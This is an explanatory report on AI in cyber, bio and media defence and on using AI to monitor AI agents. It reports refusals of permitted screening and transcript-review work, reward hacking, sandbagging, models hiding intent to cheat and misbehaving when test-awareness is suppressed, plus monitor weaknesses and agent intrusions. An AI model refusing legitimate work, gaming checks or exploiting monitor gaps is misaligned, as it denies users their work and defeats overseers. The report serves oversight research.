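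The October figure counts the patches Microsoft released, so it doesn't measure how many customers installed them. Large companies often test patches before installing them, in case one breaks something, and their staff now have far more to test. In the earlier example, the extra testing could push the users' 15 days back towards 30, while attackers need only one day.

### The PHP emergency

Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to PHP's maintainers, who released emergency patches on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

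Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would write an exploit before websites could install the fix. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

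Defenders used AI to find the flaws, apparently before any attacker had, and they had a patch ready within days of the leak becoming a danger. Some also gained time without a patch by taking their websites offline so that attackers couldn't reach them. Few organisations could do this often because it is expensive, and a bank that went offline for every critical flaw would soon lose customers.

The decoys were attacked within five days of the patch's release, so a website that took 15 days to install it, as in the earlier example, would have been exposed for at least ten. The lack of mass attacks by then may mean that website owners patched quickly, that the exploit was hard to use on ordinary sites, or that criminals were busy elsewhere. One emergency isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and attackers could still target sites that never installed the patch.

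### What attackers can now do

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built harder networks and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December. Specialists had reviewed its design for security, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra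 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Three features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. An error in the setup gave the models a head start. No security team was watching, so the models could set off alerts without being stopped. In a real company, staff might have seen the alerts and cut off the intruder, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

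The result shows that models can now find their own route through a fairly secure network, which they could not do in the spring. It can't show how often they would get past people actively defending the network, and it doesn't compare attack with defence. A company that has staff to make repairs and access to the same model could also run it against its own network for a few hundred dollars and close whatever route it found.

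Tests suggest that some targets are still too hard for AI models to attack. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither solved any in the top class, called Elite, though models have improved so quickly in 2026 that this may soon change.

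Criminals don't usually need such targets. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the American models that got into real systems during tests in the summer mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Software makers had been releasing patches at record rates, but by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within two months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using AI tools meant for testing a company's defences with its permission. Cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones had lowered the cost of attacks. None of the weaknesses the attackers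 exploited were new.

A rise in reported attacks doesn't necessarily mean that AI has caused more attacks, because organisations may have become better at noticing them. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about earlier increases. If the NCSC is right about the old weaknesses, finding more unknown flaws would not have stopped these attacks, because the victims needed to install existing patches or change a password.

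### Why attackers can use AI more freely

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that defenders can't yet use AI the way attackers can. As Martin explains Chismon's reasoning, an attack gives a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and AI agents do well at tasks with such a signal. Defenders often have no such signal, since a night without a break-in may mean that a new firewall rule kept intruders out or that nobody tried to get in.

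His other reason is that an AI agent's failures hurt defenders far more than attackers, so defenders need a much more reliable agent. If an attacker's agent makes 1,000 attempts and 1 percent succeed, the attacker has ten break-ins and has lost almost nothing on the other 990. If a company's agent makes 1,000 changes to its live systems and 1 percent go wrong, the company has ten outages, which may be as bad as the attacks it feared.

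This is a serious problem for any plan in which defensive AI responds at machine speed. Chismon's agency is building such a system, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in British government networks and critical infrastructure. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on. He advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports about new threats, and to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

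The argument applies best to actions that are hard to undo. A company can let AI search a copy of its code because a mistake won't break anything. It can also let an agent disconnect a single laptop for an hour, since at worst this interrupts one employee's work. Chismon's agency recommends judging each kind of automation by factors including how much it could affect and whether someone can reverse it. Defenders who arrange their systems so that more changes are small and reversible can give AI more of the work.

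### What would tip the balance

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that it was uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. Parts of their assessment are now out of date. They wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world, and that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. Five months later, OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack. It is still uncertain which side benefits more, because both have gained so much since February.

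The evidence is clearer on which defenders AI helps than on whether it helps defenders overall. An organisation like Microsoft, which controls its code and can pay people to check, patch and test it, probably gains more from AI than it loses. A small organisation that runs other people's software on old machines may well lose more than it gains, because its attackers have become faster while the slowest step in its own defence has hardly sped up. The usual claims that AI favours defence or attack are therefore too broad, even within software.

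Bengio and colleagues expect the balance to depend partly on choices by companies and governments. One of these is how long defenders have the strongest models to themselves. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and its later tests found smaller gaps. It warned that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If the gap is six months and maintainers take eight to install a repair, attackers will be able to get comparable models before the software is repaired.

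Restrictions on access can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, as Hugging Face found in July. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad rules could slow the spread of defensive tools. Giving vetted defenders fuller access is better than refusing everybody, though it favours organisations that are already well known.

AI security tools are hard to adopt in power grids because there is no standard way to check whether they are reliable enough. Attackers don't face this constraint, so better testing methods would help defenders almost exclusively, which is unusual in this field. Better testing would also make it easier to choose a product. Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the options.

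In the longer run, AI might help defenders most by reducing the number of flaws in software. Some researchers suggest using it to rewrite large bodies of old code to make them more secure. If a program has 100 serious flaws and defenders remove 95 of them before release, attackers with the same model have far fewer left to exploit, and users have fewer patches to install. This works only if the new code doesn't introduce as many flaws as it removes. The incomplete patches that Mierczuk and colleagues found are evidence that it might, at least when nobody with the necessary skill checks the result.

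Money could help a lot in the meantime. The volunteers who can't keep up with Anthropic's reports maintain programs that banks and governments use every day. Paying people to check reports and write patches for these programs would relieve a bottleneck that better models have so far made worse. Governments could also help with the slow installation of patches by paying hospitals and small utilities to replace equipment that no longer receives them.

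## Defences against pandemics, fraud and fabricated media

Defences against a pandemic depend on trials, factories and deliveries, which AI can't speed up as easily as work on code. Fraud and fabricated media are hard to defend against because they work by changing what a person believes, so there may be no software flaw to patch.

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to rely only on controls on the models. People can make a model more capable after its release, for instance by giving it tools or more computing time, so tests before release will miss some of what it can do.

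Companies that make DNA can help prevent a pandemic by refusing dangerous orders. If a pathogen spreads anyway, laboratories and clinics have to detect it, scientists have to design a medicine or vaccine, and factories and health workers have to make and deliver it.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies, mostly for useful work such as vaccine research. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks suppliers can make. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff consider who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible.

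In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the screening software used in the first check could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The team had generated more than 75,000 versions, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

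The team worked with the makers of the screening tools to repair them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in their preprint on the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that the repaired tools caught an average of 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. The tools perform similarly on easier material. When the US standards agency NIST sent toolmakers a baseline set of sequences, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

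This resembles what Project Glasswing is trying to do for software, but it went better. Defenders found the gap and mostly closed it before they told the public. A small number of toolmakers could make the repair for all their customers, which helped because nobody had to wait for thousands of volunteers. But the 97 percent figure depends on computer predictions of which redesigned proteins would work, and laboratory tests might change it.

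The repair has held up fairly well since. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, published in July 2026, describes a harder test of four repaired tools. Two passed without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The larger problem is that the software flags sequences by their resemblance to known dangers. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a sequence would do, which could catch a hazard that resembles nothing in the database and stop flagging harmless sequences from dangerous organisms. Such software would almost certainly require more AI.

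AI can also make the second check much cheaper. Checking the customer behind a flagged order costs about £73, compared with 53 pence for checking the sequence, according to Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 customers with simulated orders. The screeners had to check, for example, whether a customer worked at the institution named and whether they were on a sanctions list. The best model was about as accurate as the experts, at 90.2 percent compared with 89.0 percent. The AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer and the manual one $14.04. Most of the $1.18 paid for a person to make the final decision.

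The sample of 41 profiles is small, and one of the human experts builds screening software for a living. The profiles also came from real researchers, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model would recognise an impostor. Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models from OpenAI and Anthropic because they kept refusing the task on biosecurity grounds, a problem Hugging Face also had in July.

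As of July 2026, no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA suppliers to check their customers, though a draft European law may do so. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or laws on screening DNA sequences, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Many suppliers still screen neither customers nor sequences, partly because of the cost, and better screening software will help only if suppliers use it.

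### Noticing an outbreak

Infected people shed traces of a virus into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Laboratories can sample the wastewater and read the genetic material in it. Doctors' reports of unusual illnesses provide a second signal. AI can sort through the many genetic fragments in a sewage sample, pick out those that match no known sequence, and detect any that are becoming more common. It can also connect similar cases at hospitals whose doctors have no reason to contact each other.

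Earlier warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a warning that comes 12 days sooner arrives when an eighth as many people are infected. But someone has to collect the sewage and pay for the sequencing, because no AI model can detect a virus in a city that takes no samples.

Governments also have to act on the warning. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments in Europe and the Americas waited until March to impose major restrictions. Better analysis is likely to save less time than a six-week delay wastes.

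### From a binding protein to a medicine

Many medicines work by sticking to a particular protein and blocking it. A protein that sticks to the surface of a virus might stop the virus from entering cells, or help a laboratory capture it from a sample. Some groups have designed such proteins against influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19, according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*. Until recently, designing them required specialised AI models.

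On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could do much of the work of designing proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company reports that designs bound to all five of its chosen target proteins. The targets were human proteins, so the experiment did not test how the models would perform in a pandemic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a partner company made 322 of the designs, and 35 of those (10.9 percent) bound. Over half of the successes were against a single target, and another target had only one.

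Specialised models still chose the amino acids that make up each protein and decided which designs were worth making. The success rate was also lower than the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model (凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). The two experiments used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 did much better when modifying an existing antibody fragment, and 128 of 182 redesigned fragments bound.

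For a laboratory, one success in nine is quite good, because it can make a few hundred candidates and keep the ones that work. OpenAI has made it easier to find candidates, but a protein that binds may do so too weakly to matter, or may also bind to other things in the body. Even a strong and specific binder may fail to block anything important. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study that assessed 1,758 binding proteins for use in cell therapies, notes that researchers have published little guidance on what makes a designed protein effective, beyond its ability to bind.

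Designed proteins also face obstacles in the body. The kidneys quickly remove small proteins from the blood. The immune system may attack an unfamiliar protein, especially after repeated doses, and proteins can clump together at the high concentrations that patients need. *Molecular Survival Strategies Against Kidney Filtration* describes designed-protein medicines as still in their early stages. OpenAI has published no data on potency or toxicity, which will require experiments in cells, animals and people.

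### Trials, factories and delivery

Judging by the COVID-19 vaccines, faster design would save little time. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and the United States authorised it on 18 December. Instant design would have saved a few days out of eleven months. The rest of the time went mainly on trials and on building up production. A trial can't show that a vaccine prevents infection until enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill.

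Delivery took even longer. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. AI can help plan production and decide where to send supplies, but it can't make up for a shortage of factories, refrigerators or nurses.

Design matters much more for diseases that scientists don't know how to vaccinate against. They have tried for four decades to develop an HIV vaccine without success, and a new pathogen could be equally difficult. AI may also be more useful before an outbreak than during one. If it helped scientists design medicines against whole families of viruses, they could finish the early safety trials before anyone needed the medicines.

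### Fraud

In a typical voice-cloning fraud, a criminal copies someone's voice from a short recording and calls a relative or colleague to ask for money. Puri cites a survey in which a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. People are poor at spotting the fakes. In two studies Puri describes, one of images and one of audio, participants recognised about 60 percent of the fakes, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both studies are several years old, and the fakes have improved since.

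AI's share of the total harm is hard to estimate. American businesses lost $2.9 billion to email scams in 2023, but that figure includes scams that used no AI. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that AI-assisted fraud was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is were limited.

One defence is to use AI to detect cloned voices on phone calls. Its weakness is false alarms, because nearly all calls are genuine. If one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, a detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine calls will flag 90 fakes and about 10,000 genuine calls in every million. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct, so customers will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

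A bank can guard against voice-cloning scams by looking at the payment instead of the voice. If a customer who has never sent more than £500 transfers £9,000 to a new account, the bank can hold the money for a day and ask the customer to call the relative who supposedly requested it, using a number the customer already has. This works whether the voice was cloned or imitated by a person. AI helps by choosing which payments to hold, and the delay gives the victim time to think.

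### Detectors and labels

A deepfake detector is a model trained on many real and fabricated examples to find the traces a generator leaves, such as odd textures in an image or unnatural frequencies in a voice. A new generator leaves different traces, and social media sites often erase traces when they compress files. A detector that does very well on the kind of fakes it trained on can therefore do badly on the ones people encounter.

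*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages. Compared with earlier laboratory benchmarks, a standard score for telling fakes from real material fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both detectors and generators have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. The reason for the fall still applies, because developers have to collect examples of a new kind of fake before they can train a detector on it.

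*Provenance labels* record where a file came from. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made, along with a digital signature. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the record or the picture. Some AI companies also add a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that their own software can find.

A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but not of whether its caption is true. A missing label means very little, because taking a screenshot removes it and most genuine pictures never had one. Someone who runs an open-weight generator can also leave out the watermark. Labels are therefore most useful to those who want to be believed, such as news agencies and election offices. They become more useful as more cameras and websites support them, which depends more on manufacturers and platforms than on better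 AI.

### What Deezer did

Detection seems to work at scale in music streaming. The French streaming service Deezer says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It detects these tracks, labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. They make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

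In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, usually played by bots that someone had programmed to collect royalties. If that share held in 2026, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks would account for less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

Deezer's figures don't show how much of this is due to detection. Most new tracks by unknown artists get few listeners anyway, so a fair test would compare similar tracks with and without the restrictions. Still, a track that the service never recommends loses one of its main ways of reaching listeners.

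Deezer also has advantages that a voter watching a video doesn't. It receives the original file before the public hears it and controls what it recommends. Its mistakes also do little harm, since a musician whose song it mislabels can complain and get the label removed. A false video on the eve of an election may reach millions of people through private messages, where no company can check it, and a correction the following week would come after the vote.

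### Correcting false beliefs

AI may be able to talk people out of false beliefs they already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by responding to their reasons. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic.

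The first group's belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who had been 80 percent sure would end up about 64 percent sure. The effect was still there two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer leaned towards the theory. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and judged more than 99 percent of them true. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

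This is a large effect for beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. But the participants were paid to take part in a survey, and committed believers may never start such a conversation on their own.

The same ability can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version was nearly as effective. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and GPT-4o became much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories if it was told to use only accurate information. However, a propagandist running a model would not give it that instruction.

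### Where more AI would help

The weakest point in screening DNA orders is now the suppliers that don't screen. AI can't force them to screen, but it can make a legal requirement easier to accept. A government that hesitates to impose a £73 check on a small company may be more willing if the check costs a dollar or two. If AI-generated designs later stop resembling anything known, the screening software could become the weakest point again, and better AI would then be essential.

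In most countries, a pandemic early-warning system would gain more from extra sampling sites and officials with a plan for acting on an alarm than from a better model. When scientists already know roughly what medicine to make, the slow steps are trials, production and delivery. AI could save years when they don't, because design is then the slow step.

Efforts to prevent fraud depend heavily on who bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a payment, up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason to buy better detection and to put up with complaints about delays. Against fabricated media, more AI would help most on services like Deezer that can scan everything people upload and are willing to act on what they find. It would help least in private conversations, where people have to decide for themselves whom to trust.

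## Can AI be trusted to watch other AI?

Deezer can scan every upload because each track is one short file. Companies that run AI agents have far more to check. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents, it had to go through 481 million *transcripts*, which are records of a model's instructions, reasoning and actions. Even if every transcript were short, reading them all would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). If each took one minute to read, about 4,500 people would need a year to finish them.

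Even a small number of transcripts can be too much for people to read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had only about 1,300, but many ran to millions of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that models process. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence and warned that the AI may have made errors nobody caught. A company that refuses to use AI monitors will leave most of what its agents do unmonitored.

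### What monitors read

The simplest AI monitor reads requests and answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic has Claude do this for its own conversations. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

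With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI monitor flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI monitors, so they leave out any harm that both missed. But since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, which is better evidence that it works.

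An agent may work for days after a single request, so a monitor also has to read its actions and judge them together as well as individually. An agent that opens a customer list, writes a summary and sends an email has done three ordinary things, but it may have sent the list to a stranger. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company now has a monitor that reads the whole sequence for signs that an agent is crossing a limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

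OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be low severity.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a plan before they carry it out. By March, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents was reading this reasoning along with the agents' actions and sending suspicious cases to people. The monitor reviewed sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*), so it could help staff learn from an incident but not interrupt one.

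Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe an OpenAI experiment in which they penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model stopped revealing the intention but still often cheated. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong pressure of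 this kind on a model's reasoning, because developers may then lose a way to learn what the model is doing.

Monitors can also read a model's *activations*, the numbers inside it as it works. One tool for this is a *probe*, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in those numbers. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, used probes to detect *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. It compared a model's average activations on simple made-up examples of code and found a pattern that accompanied cheating. The pattern was also strong when the model read about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, which suggests that it represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code. Probes for this pattern caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed.

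A probe finds only what researchers built it to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, which translates activations into ordinary text. One model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Leaving out something important makes this harder, so the descriptions become more informative over time.

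Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards rebuilding the numbers accurately and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description may be convincing but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods.

Reading a model's activations can correct the results of a test that looks only at behaviour. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. The model did nothing wrong, but in over 80 percent of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. When researchers weakened the activations that seemed to carry this suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 9 percent of scenarios, though the figure was usually 5 percent or less. Anthropic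 did not conclude that the model was scheming, and thought that noticing a test mostly reminded it of its principles, but the original failure rate of zero was still too low.

### A million false alarms

Nearly everything agents do is harmless, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose agents take a billion actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would catch 950 harmful actions and miss 50, but it would also raise about a million false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 80,000 hours, or a year's work for over 40 people.

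A second monitor can check the alarms before a person does. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 900 of the 950 true alarms and only about 1,000 of the million false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms will then be real, and one person could check them all in about a month. But the two monitors together will miss nearly 100 harmful actions, while the first alone would miss 50.

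This improvement depends almost entirely on the two monitors making independent errors. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and reads the same material, it will probably confirm every false alarm. Even a small overlap in their errors can greatly increase the number of false alarms confirmed. Suppose one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms comes from a mistake the second also makes, perhaps because both learned to flag a certain harmless command. The second monitor will confirm all 100,000 of those, and about 900 of the rest.

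| Who checks the billion actions | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 950 | About 1,000,000 |
| Two monitors with independent errors | About 900 | About 1,000 |
| Two monitors that share one false alarm in ten | About 900 | About 101,000 |
| Two identical monitors | 950 | About 1,000,000 |

Shared mistakes matter just as much when monitors miss harm. If a company used a second monitor to check the actions that the first one passed as harmless, a copy of the first would find none of the 50 harmful actions among them. A weaker monitor of a different kind, which caught only half of all harmful actions, would be a better addition because it would find about 25 of the 50 if its errors were independent.

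There is good reason to expect some overlap, because developers often train their models on similar text and in similar ways, and may build the monitor from the same model as the agent. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". This doesn't prove that a model from another company would have done better. Hall and Thompson are starting to study whether models judge other models from the same company too favourably.

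A monitor's alarms are much more reliable when misbehaviour is common. Goodfire tested three open-weight models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. Its definition was broad and included copying a solution from memory after being told to work it out. If half of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor with the error rates above will catch 475 of them and raise, on average, less than one false alarm. Monitors are therefore most practical for everyday misbehaviour and hardest to use against the rare disasters that people most want to prevent.

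### How much a fallible monitor can do

Hall and Thompson measured the trade-off between catching misbehaviour and raising false alarms, using real transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. They allowed each AI monitor to flag 5 percent of the innocent transcripts. At that rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the *sandbagging* (hiding an ability during a test). Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by telling models to do badly, so the monitors might do better or worse on a model that sandbags unprompted.

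Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts at all. Safeguards had also stopped models from helping Hugging Face's investigators and from checking customers who order DNA. A company that plans to use a model as a monitor needs to know beforehand that it will do the job.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not good enough when catching almost every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. An estimate can be fairly accurate even when most flags are wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 9 percent of transcripts, and earlier tests showed that it catches 80 percent of bad ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. The estimate is then that about 5.3 percent of all transcripts are bad, because the monitor would correctly flag about 4.3 percent of the total and wrongly flag about 4.7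 percent, making 9 percent. A company could use these estimates to see whether a new model misbehaves more than the last one, as long as the monitor's error rates stay the same.

### Monitors in use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of checks on the company's internal agents. The first layer is probes that read activations, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a response by people.

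Cost is a good reason for this order. If a thorough AI review cost one cent, reviewing a billion actions would cost $10 million. Reviewing only the million that a cheap probe had flagged would cost $10,000. However, if each layer sees only what the one before it passes on, later layers can remove false alarms but can't catch any harm the probe missed.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that, in three weeks of testing, outsiders found gaps in the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and to every *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

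OpenAI also says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Henry points out that this monitor was not running at the time, so the breach is not evidence that it fails. OpenAI's claim is only weak evidence that the monitor works, because the company made it after learning what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, as the one in June showed.

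As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during or after the breach. Anthropic is further along in using such evidence. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text now support monitors in the company's live products. But Anthropic does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence. The company has an incentive to present its research favourably, so its caution deserves some weight.

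Most companies that use agents can't develop such methods themselves. On 28 September, Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring agents and, if necessary, cutting them off from other systems. More than 100 other companies were involved, according to Bomey and Sabin. With an open-source platform, small companies can use a monitor they couldn't have built, and outsiders can check the code for mistakes.

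If thousands of companies adopt the same monitor, however, they will share its mistakes, and an agent whose behaviour goes unnoticed at one company could go unnoticed at all of them. Companies can reduce this risk by running different models as monitors on a common platform. Quarantine also makes false alarms more disruptive, since a company that wrongly cuts off an agent may interrupt a delivery or a payment. Quarantine is easier to justify when staff can quickly restore the agent's access.

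None of these companies relies on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training models to behave well, running them in isolated environments and blocking dangerous actions. An isolated environment protects people even when the monitor makes a mistake, though isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face breach.

### Who watches the monitor?

If people need an AI monitor because they can't check an agent's work, they may not be able to check the monitor's work either. A second AI could watch the monitor, but then someone would have to check the second AI. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Carlsmith's plan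 to use trusted models to help control more capable ones faces the same objection.

The objection is most serious when the monitor might take the agent's side. Claude's assessment of its own conversations works well when the danger is a criminal customer, because Claude has no reason to protect them. If Claude itself were pursuing a harmful plan, its own report could hardly be trusted. Asking a separate copy of Claude might not help, since the copy could have the same aims.

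One option is to use a weaker model that people have better reason to trust. Developers may be fairly sure that an older model can't carry out a secret plan, and they will have had longer to study its mistakes. Though less capable than the agent, it can still read the agent's reasoning, look up records that the agent didn't write, and pass anything it doesn't understand to a person. But as the gap in ability grows, it will either understand less of what it reads or refer so much to people that they can't keep up. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the monitor is capable enough.

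Another answer is to use monitors with different designs. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who says that reading a model's internal activity is worthwhile "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses many things. A probe that reads this activity, a model from another company and a simple rule that blocks access to payment systems are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way. Models from different companies may still have more in common than their owners think. Companies can measure this by giving several monitors the same labelled transcripts and counting how often they make the same mistakes, which is more informative than comparing average scores.

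People can also check a sample of the monitor's decisions, which works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare ones. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the monitor passed as harmless and find no harm, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the actions it passed are harmful. But in the example of a billion actions, the monitor missed only 50, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in 2,000 of containing any of them.

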